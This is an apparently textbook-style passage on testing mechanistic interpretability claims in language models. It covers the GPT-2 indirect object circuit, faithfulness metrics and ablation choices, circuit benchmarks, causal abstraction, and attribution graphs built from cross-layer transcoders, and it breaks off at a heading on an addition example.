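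Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could instead represent the information twice, with the two effects normally cancelling, but think this is unlikely to happen in as many layers as their results would require.

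The algebra still holds despite the dispute, but a successful patch along one direction needs further evidence that the model normally uses that direction. The risk of a misleading result is greatest when researchers search for directions that produce the desired output, because the search can find dormant pathways. SAE training doesn't reward effects on the output, so SAE directions should be less prone to this problem. But choosing features by their effects brings back some of the risk, and strongly steering a normally inactive feature can also activate a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

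### Where the feature came from and how it acts

Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature passes all these tests. Ablating it at "Jordan" lowers the logit for "basketball" by 3 and hardly changes other answers. Like a patch at one layer, this doesn't show which earlier steps produced the feature. It also doesn't show how the feature affects the output, because the drop of 3 is the total over every path from the feature to the answer. The effect might come from a single path through a later "basketball" feature, or one path might raise the logit by 5 while another, through a feature for baseball, which Jordan also played, lowers it by 2. Makelov and colleagues could confirm that one of their directions was faithful because earlier work had mapped the attention heads involved in the task, which let them test the direction against those heads as well as the final answer.

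## Testing a circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers

The map of attention heads that Makelov and colleagues used comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The circuit it describes is one of the most studied in any language model, and researchers have tried most circuit tests on it. These tests check whether the circuit includes the right heads and whether they work as described.

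### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject. They generated such prompts from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and scored the model by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 prompts, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. The 99.3% figure compares only the two names. The right name's average probability was 49%, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on the task was 79.7%.

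A model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the one that appears twice, and outputting the other. Wang and colleagues concluded that 26 attention heads carry out this procedure.

| Heads | Number | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | Record at each token which token came before it |
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", find the first one and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same position, using the previous token heads |
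| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this information to the last token and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy the name if the name movers are ablated |

The researchers found the heads by working backwards from the output with path patching, taking replacement values from prompts with three unrelated names, none repeated. Replacing what three late heads, called name movers, send to the output lowered the score sharply. To check that these heads copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended entirely to a given name. More than 95% of the time, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They then looked for the earlier heads that determine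 where the name movers attend, and continued in this way towards the input.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Faithfulness is how closely a circuit alone reproduces the full model's behaviour. To measure it, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit, and also the circuit's own heads at token positions where the circuit doesn't use them. They replaced each ablated output with its average over three-name prompts from the same template. This removes information about which name repeats but keeps what all the prompts share, such as that a name should come next. The circuit alone scored 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's 3.56.

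Wang and colleagues kept all the MLPs in place when they tested the 26-head circuit. Ablating any single MLP except the first did little damage, but ablating all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The 87% therefore measures the 26 heads together with all the MLPs. Wang and colleagues did not explain what the MLPs contribute.

A circuit can also be faithful while leaving out much of what the model uses. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers in the full model, the score fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. They also compared their circuit with a simpler one that had no negative or backup name movers and only the clearest examples of some other groups. The simpler circuit has half as many heads, yet its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, which makes it the better circuit by faithfulness alone.

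Circuit completeness is meant to catch such omissions. If the circuit $C$ contains everything that matters, then ablating any set $K$ of its heads should have the same effect in the circuit as in the full model $M$. With $F$ as the average score, this difference should be small for every $K$:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K) \rvert$$

When $K$ is the three name movers, the full model still scores about 3.4 without them, but a circuit that also lacks the backup heads has little left to copy the name, so the difference between the two scores is large.

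There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all. Wang and colleagues tested random sets and whole groups of heads, and the 26-head circuit did well on both, while the simpler circuit did badly. They then built sets one head at a time, each time adding the head that increased the difference most. These sets produced differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the full model's score, and the two circuits did about equally badly on them. The sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and the earlier tests missed the sets on which it does worst.

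Minimality asks whether each head is needed. Ablating a backup name mover on its own shows little, because it is idle while the name movers work. The researchers therefore chose a set $K$ to ablate first for each head $v$, and measured how much ablating $v$ then changed the score:

$$\lvert F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K) \rvert$$

Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the full model's score. The researchers picked a favourable $K$ for each head, so this result shows that every head can matter under some condition, but not that it matters in the intact model.

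Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict mistakes. If the model relies on repetition to rule out "John", then repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. They inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day", and the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of "John" instead lowered the figure to 0.4%, so adding a sentence didn't by itself cause the errors. They concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without the circuit.

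### How the ablation changes the score

The 87% is the circuit's score divided by the full model's. It doesn't allow for the possibility that a model with everything ablated might still prefer the right name. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, use a normalised version that subtracts this baseline from both:

$$f = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Here $\varnothing$ is the circuit with no parts, which means the model with everything ablated. Suppose that the circuit scores 3.3, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the full model 4.0. Then

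$$f = \frac{3.3 - 0.5}{4.0 - 0.5} = \frac{2.8}{3.5} = 0.80$$

The baseline depends on what replaces the ablated activations. The numbers in the table are again invented, and the circuit's score stays at 3.3 and the full model's at 4.0.

| Replacement values | Everything ablated | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average over three-name prompts | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| Zero | 1.5 | 0.72 |
| The same prompt with the names swapped | −4.0 | 0.91 |

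In the last row, replacing everything gives exactly the model's output on the swapped prompt, where the model prefers the other name by 4.0. A circuit with no preference between the names would then score 0.5. In practice the circuit's own score changes too, because the replacement values also feed into the parts that remain.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) measured how much such choices matter for published circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two tested their circuits the same way. On the indirect object circuit, replacing heads with values from a single three-name prompt gave a lower faithfulness score than using an average over prompts. Ablating at every token position lowered the score further, while ablating individual connections instead of whole heads raised it, in one case to a median well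 above 100%. Averaging over more prompts also raised the score.

The result also depends on the order of the arithmetic. If the full model scores 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, while the circuit scores 2 on both, averaging the scores first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures the other way. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. A circuit can therefore have a good average even if it scores too high on some prompts and too low on others. Reporting the spread across prompts would show this.

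Some of these differences are more than noise, because the choice of ablation partly determines which task the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer whose weights came from a known program, which calculates the share of tokens so far that are the letter x. One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection therefore appears unnecessary when its value is replaced with one from another input, but replacing the value with zero removes the positions and breaks the program. An earlier comparison of automatic circuit-finding methods had counted such connections as part of the correct answer, although the methods searched with values from other inputs. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

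The choice of ablation therefore depends on what the circuit is meant to explain. Zero ablation suits an investigator who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name at all. If the investigator only wants to know how the model chooses between names, replacing activations with their averages over similar prompts is more suitable.

### Hypothesis tests

A score of 87% doesn't say whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests that a circuit passes or fails:

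- Preservation: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to outscore the full model as the reverse. They allowed a probability between 0.4 and 0.6.
- Localisation: after ablating the circuit, what is left of the model should have scores that are statistically independent of the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any one connection should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

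These tests were applied to six published circuits. Two come from compiled transformers like the one that counts the letter x, so the correct circuit is known. The induction circuit continues repeated text, such as completing "Durs" as "Dursley" when "Dursley" appeared earlier. The docstring circuit predicts the next argument name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

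| Circuit | Preservation | Localisation | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that fail everything are the only ones from GPT-2 small. The induction and docstring circuits come from much smaller transformers.

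Preservation is a strict test. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would lose every comparison and fail, even though the difference hardly matters. A pass is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test found no strong evidence against the circuit, which can happen if there are too few prompts. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the preservation and localisation tests miss a real fault.

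The minimality failures are easier to interpret. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's connections, and about 20% of the indirect object circuit's, with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with the earlier finding that every head in the indirect object circuit matters, because Wang and colleagues first ablated other heads to bring out each head's contribution, while Shi and colleagues removed single connections from an otherwise intact circuit.

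Failing the strict tests doesn't make a circuit arbitrary. In a more lenient test, Shi and colleagues compared each circuit with random ones. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Ablating each of the four circuits found in trained models also did more damage than ablating random connections outside it.

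The damage caused by ablating a circuit is an unreliable measure by itself. Ablating the greater-than or indirect object circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model when the replacement values came from altered prompts. This is possibly because replacing everything gives the model's normal behaviour on the altered prompt, while replacing only some parts mixes two prompts in a way that never occurs naturally. The effect disappeared with zero ablation.

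### A benchmark for circuit-finding methods

Automatic methods now find many circuits, so researchers also need to know which methods to trust. Mueller and colleagues' Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for methods that find circuits and another for methods that find where a model represents a particular variable. The tasks include indirect object identification, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters.

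In the circuit track, a method ranks the model's connections by importance. The researchers build circuits from the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to the whole model, and calculate the normalised faithfulness $f$ of each. If $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections, the two measures are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k) \rvert\,dk$$

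The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that do the task better, while the circuit-model distance (CMD) is closer to 0 for circuits that behave more like the model. A change to a circuit can improve one score and worsen the other. For example, leaving out the negative name movers, which suppress the correct name, might raise $f$ to 1.3. This improves CPR but adds 0.3 to the distance that CMD measures. CMD is the better measure of explanations because an explanation should cover the parts that hurt performance as well as those that help.

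Measuring the exact effect of every connection requires a separate run of the model for each one. Attribution patching takes much less compute because it estimates all the effects at once from the model's gradients. Versions with integrated gradients repeat the estimate at several points between the two prompts and average the results. The table gives CMD for some of the methods. Its last column gives the probability that a method ranks a connection in a known circuit above one outside it, measured on a small network that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain that circuit.

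| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Multiple choice, Llama | Harder science questions, Llama | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | – | – | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

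All these methods are far better than chance at finding circuits that imitate the model, though their advantage is smaller on the science questions. Mueller and colleagues rank the version with integrated gradients over inputs best overall. Exact patching had the best CMD on GPT-2 small but, as the last column shows, ranked the connections of the known circuit worse than chance, so imitation alone may not be enough to judge a method by. The two results come from different networks, and the researchers ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow. But exact patching also tests each connection separately, so it can miss connections that matter only in combination.

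*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a later competition that used the benchmark. Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, and no method was best on both CMD and CPR. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the best entry's CMD was 0.02, the same as exact patching, and averaging several methods raised the best CPR from 2.30 to 2.43. Another team dropped connections that helped on some samples of prompts and hurt on others. This gave very low CMD scores on most tasks but 0.45 on multiple choice in Llama, much worse than attribution patching.

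### Testing the algorithm as well as the location

A circuit can contain the right heads even if the explanation of what they compute is wrong. Wang and colleagues claimed that the duplicate token and induction heads pass on the position of the first "John", not the name itself. Ablation alone could not show which information mattered. To test the claim, they replaced these heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that had other names in the same positions, and the score hardly changed. When the replacements came from prompts with a different position, the score fell almost as far as when they replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads directly.

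Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses this kind of replacement to test a whole explanation. The researcher states what information each part of the network carries. The test replaces each part's activation with one from a random prompt that shares that information but differs in everything else. If the explanation is right, the model should do the task about as well as before. A part that feeds several later parts may need a different replacement for each, so the test treats every path from input to output separately. Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, which often makes the full test impractical. Vague explanations also pass too easily. If the researcher claims that a head carries all the information in the prompt, the test can't replace its activation with anything different, so that claim can't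 fail.

Causal abstraction instead begins with an explicit algorithm and asks whether the model responds to interventions as the algorithm does. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding two-digit numbers by carrying the one. In 17+25, the last digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1. In 30+47 it is 0. An interchange intervention tests whether the model represents the carry:

1. Run the algorithm on 17+25, but set the carry to its value in 30+47. The answer becomes 32 instead of 42.
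2. Run the model on 17+25, but replace the features believed to represent the carry with their values from 30+47.
3. Check whether the model also answers 32.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of prompt pairs on which the two answers agree. This is a more demanding test than ablation because the model has to give a specific wrong answer, which general damage is unlikely to produce.

The researcher also has to find the features to replace. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activation so that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts. In the benchmark's second track, Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with methods that select from SAE features or from the activation's original coordinates. They hypothesised that a model answers multiple-choice questions by working out the position of the right option and then retrieving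 its letter. The table shows accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Method | Position of the answer | Letter | Carry in addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 77% (91%) | 94% (100%) | 54% (65%) |
| Original coordinates | 66% (73%) | 86% (100%) | 47% (58%) |
| SAE features | 58% (65%) | 80% (99%) | 38% (55%) |
| Whole activation | 46% (68%) | 77% (100%) | 35% (45%) |

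The results support the two-step account of multiple choice but give little support to the carrying algorithm. In Gemma 2 2B, the carry results were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may not represent a carry, or may represent it in a form that a rotation can't isolate. SAE features did no better than the original coordinates. DAS has an advantage over both because it builds its directions from examples of the desired effect.

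### Checking every intermediate step

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing judge an explanation by the model's final answer. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, argue that an explanation should also match the intermediate states. They require two translations for each step of an explanation. One turns the model's activations into the symbols that the explanation uses, and the other turns the symbols back into activations. With these, they set four conditions, which they call axioms:

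| | The symbols match the model's state | The model's answer survives replacement |
|---|---|---|
| One step, starting from the model's own state | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All steps so far, starting from the input | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The bottom row matters because errors can accumulate across steps. If each of ten steps, tested alone, fails on 5% of inputs, the whole sequence could fail on half of them. For each condition, the researchers report $\epsilon$, an upper estimate of the share of inputs on which the condition fails.

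They tested a well-known explanation by Nanda and colleagues of a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers $a$ and $b$ and gives the remainder after division by 113. On this account, the model represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, and combines them with identities such as

$$\cos(w_k(a+b)) = \cos(w_k a)\cos(w_k b) - \sin(w_k a)\sin(w_k b)$$

It then gives every possible answer $c$ the score $\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$ and picks the highest. For 100 + 20, the right answer is $c = 7$, which makes $a+b-c$ equal to 113. Every angle is then a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the score reaches its maximum of 5.

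The original evidence resembled the two single-step conditions. Palumbo and colleagues checked all four conditions and found no failures, which gives an $\epsilon$ of 0.000335. But the intermediate values are continuous, so they had to decide when two values count as equal. For the middle step, they treated two states as equal if both led to the same later results. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the explanation's state failed to match the model's on every input. The explanation therefore captures everything that affects the answer but doesn't reproduce the model's numbers. Because equality at the middle step was defined by later results, the check on that step is also much less independent of the final answer.

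In another experiment, they trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula can be true, and wrote two descriptions of the 34 neurons that do most of the computation. The simpler description got at least one neuron wrong on about 31% of formulas, and the more complex one on about 18%. But replacing the neurons with the simpler description changed the model's answer on only 0.3% of formulas, compared with 1.3% for the more complex one. Checking only the answers would therefore have favored the description that predicted the neurons less accurately, so it is worth checking the internals too.

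### When any algorithm fits any network

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear maps. In the competition's second track, one team added nonlinear steps to the training of DAS and raised the average accuracy of changing a city's country in Llama from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough map might find variables that the model doesn't contain.

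*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map from a network's activations to an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm that solves a task counts as an abstraction of every network that solves it. The most important assumptions are that different inputs never produce the same activation and that every output is reachable from some activation at each layer. Because the activation identifies the input, the map, rather than the network, can compute the value of the algorithm's variable and store it in the coordinates to be swapped. After the swap, the reverse map can supply whichever activation makes the later layers give the required answer.

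They also showed that such maps can be learned, using the indirect object task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is the first or the second of the two. With flexible nonlinear maps, interchange intervention accuracy was perfect on randomly initialised models of every size, even though these models can't do the task. In the largest model, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy on the task.

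The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, which is one possible defence. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their construction is an extreme form of overfitting, and that the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. But they scored the maps in their experiments on prompts held out from training, so those maps did generalise to new prompts of the same kind. Mueller and colleagues' private test set is harder to overfit, since it uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data.

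Another defence is to allow only linear maps, as most researchers already do. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have such variables. If that remains true, the restriction will exclude little. Sutter and colleagues are more wary of it because they see strong evidence that neural networks represent some concepts nonlinearly, which a linear search would miss. Linear maps can also mislead, because the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described need only a single direction. The conditions set by Palumbo and colleagues do not remove the problem either, because the researcher also chooses the maps used as translations, which were linear for modular addition.

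Researchers can check any kind of map by also fitting it to a copy of the network with random weights. In the Pythia experiments, this control would have revealed the problem with the flexible maps, because they did as well on the random models as on any trained one.

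## Testing an attribution graph

Unlike the attention heads in the indirect object circuit, which are parts of GPT-2 itself, the features in an attribution graph belong to a second network that researchers train to imitate the model under study. An investigator therefore has to test how well the second network describes the model, as well as whether the parts of the circuit matter. Ameisen and colleagues introduced attribution graphs built from cross-layer transcoders (CLTs), along with most of the tests for them.

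### From transcoder to replacement model

At each token, the CLT features of layer $\ell$ read the residual stream $x^{\ell}$, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a threshold to zero:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

The CLT's prediction of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write to it:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

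Training minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on active features, summed over all layers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \lVert \hat{y}^{\ell} - y^{\ell} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_{i} \tanh\left(c\,\lVert W_{\text{dec},i}^{\ell} \rVert\, a_i^{\ell}\right)$$

The tanh function levels off at 1, so a very strong feature adds little more to the penalty than a fairly strong one, and the penalty acts roughly like a count of active features. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which about 88 were active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

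To build the replacement model, the researchers replace all the MLP outputs at once with the CLT's predictions and leave the attention heads unchanged. This is a hard test because each layer receives the imperfect output of earlier layers, which differs from the CLT's training inputs, and one large error can make the final output wrong. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50% of test prompts. To exclude easy cases, the researchers kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Because the replacement model doesn't use the original MLPs, a match is real evidence that it works like the original, although the two can still reach the same token by different steps.

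### The local replacement model

A network that gives a different answer half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model, which differs from the replacement model in three ways:

- At every layer and token, it adds back the CLT's error on this prompt, $\varepsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat{y}^{\ell}$, as a fixed vector.
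- Attention patterns stay as they were when the original model processed the prompt.
- The factors by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer also stay fixed.

The local replacement model's outputs match the original model's exactly, whatever the CLT predicts, because each MLP output in the local model is $\hat{y}^{\ell} + \varepsilon^{\ell}$, which equals $y^{\ell}$. Even a CLT that always predicted zero would give an exact match, because the error vectors would then contain the entire output of every MLP, so the match is not evidence that the CLT is accurate. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it. An informative test therefore has to make the same change to both models and check whether they respond alike.

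### Nodes and edges

The attribution graph describes the local replacement model. It has a node for each active feature at each token, for each token's embedding, for each error vector, and for each of the likeliest output tokens. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's threshold. The direct effect of a source feature $s$ on the input to a target feature $t$ is then

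$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \left(W_{\text{dec},s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\right)^{T} J_{\ell \to \ell_t}\, W_{\text{enc},t}$$

Here $J$ describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from layer $\ell$ at the source's token to the target's layer and token. Suppose a "Michael Jordan" feature has a strength of 4 and writes to layers 5, 6 and 7. After the attention heads have carried its three decoder vectors to the token "of", their dot products with the encoder of a basketball feature in layer 8 are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. These add up to 0.5, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 = 2. If the other edges into the basketball feature add up to 1, its total input is 3, and it is active if its threshold is below 3.

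In the local replacement model, the sum is exact, so the graph fully accounts for every active feature's strength. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

### Scoring how much comes from errors

Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Both start from a table $A$ of edge weights with their signs removed, scaled so that the inputs to each node add up to 1. An entry of $A$ gives the share of one node's input that comes directly from another. $A^2$ gives the influence along paths of two steps, $A^3$ along paths of three, and so on. The influence matrix adds them all up:

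$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Take a graph with four nodes: a token, an error node, a feature and an output. The feature gets 0.75 of its input from the token and 0.25 from the error node. The output gets 0.8 from the feature and 0.2 from the error node. In that order, with targets as rows and sources as columns,

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.75 & 0.25 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

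The bottom row of $B$ gives each node's influence on the output. The feature's influence is 0.80, the token's is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, and the error node's is 0.2 directly plus 0.8 × 0.25 through the feature, or 0.40.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the tokens rather than at error nodes. Here it is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.40) = 0.60. The graph completeness score instead takes the share of each node's input that doesn't come from errors, and averages these shares with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, and the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.75:

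$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.75}{1 + 0.8} = \frac{1.4}{1.8} \approx 0.78$$

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it includes partial credit for the path from the error node through the feature to the output. The whole path counts against the replacement score, but the step from the feature to the output counts toward completeness.

The score of 0.78 includes only nodes that have inputs. A program that also counted the token and the error node, neither of which has any input from errors, would give 2.4/2.8, or 0.86. Scores from different software are therefore comparable only if the programs count the same nodes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes stricter versions of both scores on the website Neuronpedia that give credit only to features the analyst has grouped. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context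 Attribution* (2026) calculated both scores for 300 conversations of two, four and six turns and found that both rose with the number of turns, for reasons that are still unclear.

Neither score involves running the original model on anything new, so a graph of meaningless features could score well. Removing the signs can also hide errors. Suppose a feature gets +10 from one token, −9 from another and +1 from an error node. The error supplies half of the net input of 2, but counts as only 5% of the total when the signs are removed.

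### Cross-layer and per-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders (PLTs) on the 18-layer model. The table shows example graphs built from 10 million features of each kind. The scores come from the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via" and the path lengths from "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:".

| | Per-layer | Cross-layer |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 0.78 | 0.80 |
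| Replacement | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Average path from token to output | 3.7 steps | 2.3 steps |

On a larger set of prompts, moving from PLTs to CLTs also improved the scores more than any other change the researchers tried.

The two kinds of transcoder have nearly equal completeness scores, but the CLT has a much higher replacement score, probably mainly because its paths are shorter and only slightly because it explains each step better. If each step in the CLT's graph gets 80% of its input from sources other than errors, a path of 2.3 steps keeps 0.80^2.3, or 0.60, of its influence free of errors. For the other transcoder, at 78% and 3.7 steps, the figure is 0.78^3.7, or 0.40. These estimates are close to the actual replacement scores, even though the path lengths come from a different prompt.

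A graph with fewer steps is easier to read. On the Copenhagen prompt, the PLT graph contains a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the CLT graph replaces them with features in layer 1. Such chains are common because the residual stream of many models grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep amplifying information to stop it from being drowned out. But a shorter path is an improvement only if the original model does nothing important in the steps that the CLT skips, and the replacement score can't be used to test that.

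### Constrained patching

To test a graph against the original model, researchers change a feature's strength and see how later features and the output change. This is harder with a CLT than with an SAE because a CLT feature writes to many layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 writes 2 units to the output of layer 2 and 1 unit to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may have produced its unit only because it read the 2 units from layer 2. If a researcher adds both contributions while the model runs, layer 3 produces 1 unit in response to the 2 units and the researcher adds another, so the total is 4 units instead of 3.

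Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and save its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. They choose a feature, a multiplier $M$ and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, they add $(M-1)\,a_s$ times the feature's decoder vector to the saved MLP output, and fix the output at that value.
4. They let the layers after the range run normally, with attention patterns still fixed, and record the later features and the logits.

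Setting $M$ to 0 ablates the feature. In their case studies, the researchers usually set it to −1, which reverses the feature's contribution. Fixing the outputs overwrites any indirect effects inside the range. Iterative patching, an alternative, includes these effects by recalculating the features layer by layer, but errors build up because it repeatedly encodes and decodes activations.

### Direct edges pass almost automatically

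Suppose that the graph has an edge from feature A to feature B, and a researcher suppresses A to check it. If the range extends up to the layer where B reads the residual stream, the only change that reaches B is the change in A's own contribution. This contribution travels through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads, exactly as in the formula for the edge. The change in B's input is therefore

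$$\Delta h_B = (M - 1)\, A_{A \to B}$$

This result follows from algebra, so the test can't fail. It would pass even if A's decoder vectors and B's encoder vector were random. When the range ends earlier, a pass isn't guaranteed, but Ameisen and colleagues still describe the direct interactions as nearly forced to pass.

The real test of an attribution graph is whether suppressing a feature has the predicted effects further downstream. Suppose the graph predicts that feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit for some token. B and C exist only in the CLT. For the prediction to hold in the original model, a real MLP has to respond to the loss of A by writing less of what B writes, and a later MLP has to do the same for C. The way the graph is built doesn't guarantee this. A researcher who suppresses A therefore learns little from the fall in B, but learns something from the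 effects on C and the final answer.

For example, the model completes the "National Digital Analytics Group" prompt with the acronym "DAG". In the attribution graph for this prompt, the word "Digital" activates features for saying D, which contribute to features for saying "DA" and then "DAG". When the researchers suppressed the group of "Digital" features, activity fell in the features for saying D and in the later ones for "DA". The fall in the "DA" features is the better evidence because it depends partly on how the MLPs in between respond.

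### Choosing the layer and the strength

The researchers also have to decide where the range ends and how strongly to suppress a feature. In the case studies, they tried different end layers for each group of features and used the one that lowered the correct answer's logit the most. Choosing the layer this way makes a large effect on the logit more likely. Suppose that suppressing an irrelevant feature would lower the logit by a certain amount 10% of the time at any given end layer. If the results at 17 layers were independent, at least one would reach that amount 83% of the time (1 − 0.9^17). Neighbouring layers tend to give similar results, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 10%. The effects on other features are less likely to be inflated in this way, because the researchers didn't choose the layer to maximise them.

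The strength of an intervention raises a similar problem. Suppressing the "say A" group with $M = -1$ had only a minor effect on the acronym, while $M = -5$ had a clear one. The minor effect doesn't necessarily count against the graph, since the group contained only one feature, compared with six in the "say D" group, and the error nodes may carry part of the same signal. But the more a researcher increases the strength to get an effect, the weaker the result is as evidence about the model's normal computation.

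One remedy is to choose the layer and strength on some prompts and report the effect on others. Another is to run the same search for random groups of active features and check whether the group from the graph still has a larger effect.

An analyst can also use the graph to predict the whole pattern across layers, which avoids having to choose a single range of layers. The "Analytics" features affect the acronym mainly through features in layer 13 and later. As the range is extended from layer 1, the effect should therefore level off before layer 13 and then shrink, because a range that includes the later features prevents them from responding. Predicting this curve in advance carries a much greater risk of being wrong than reporting only its highest point.

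### The addition 36 + 59

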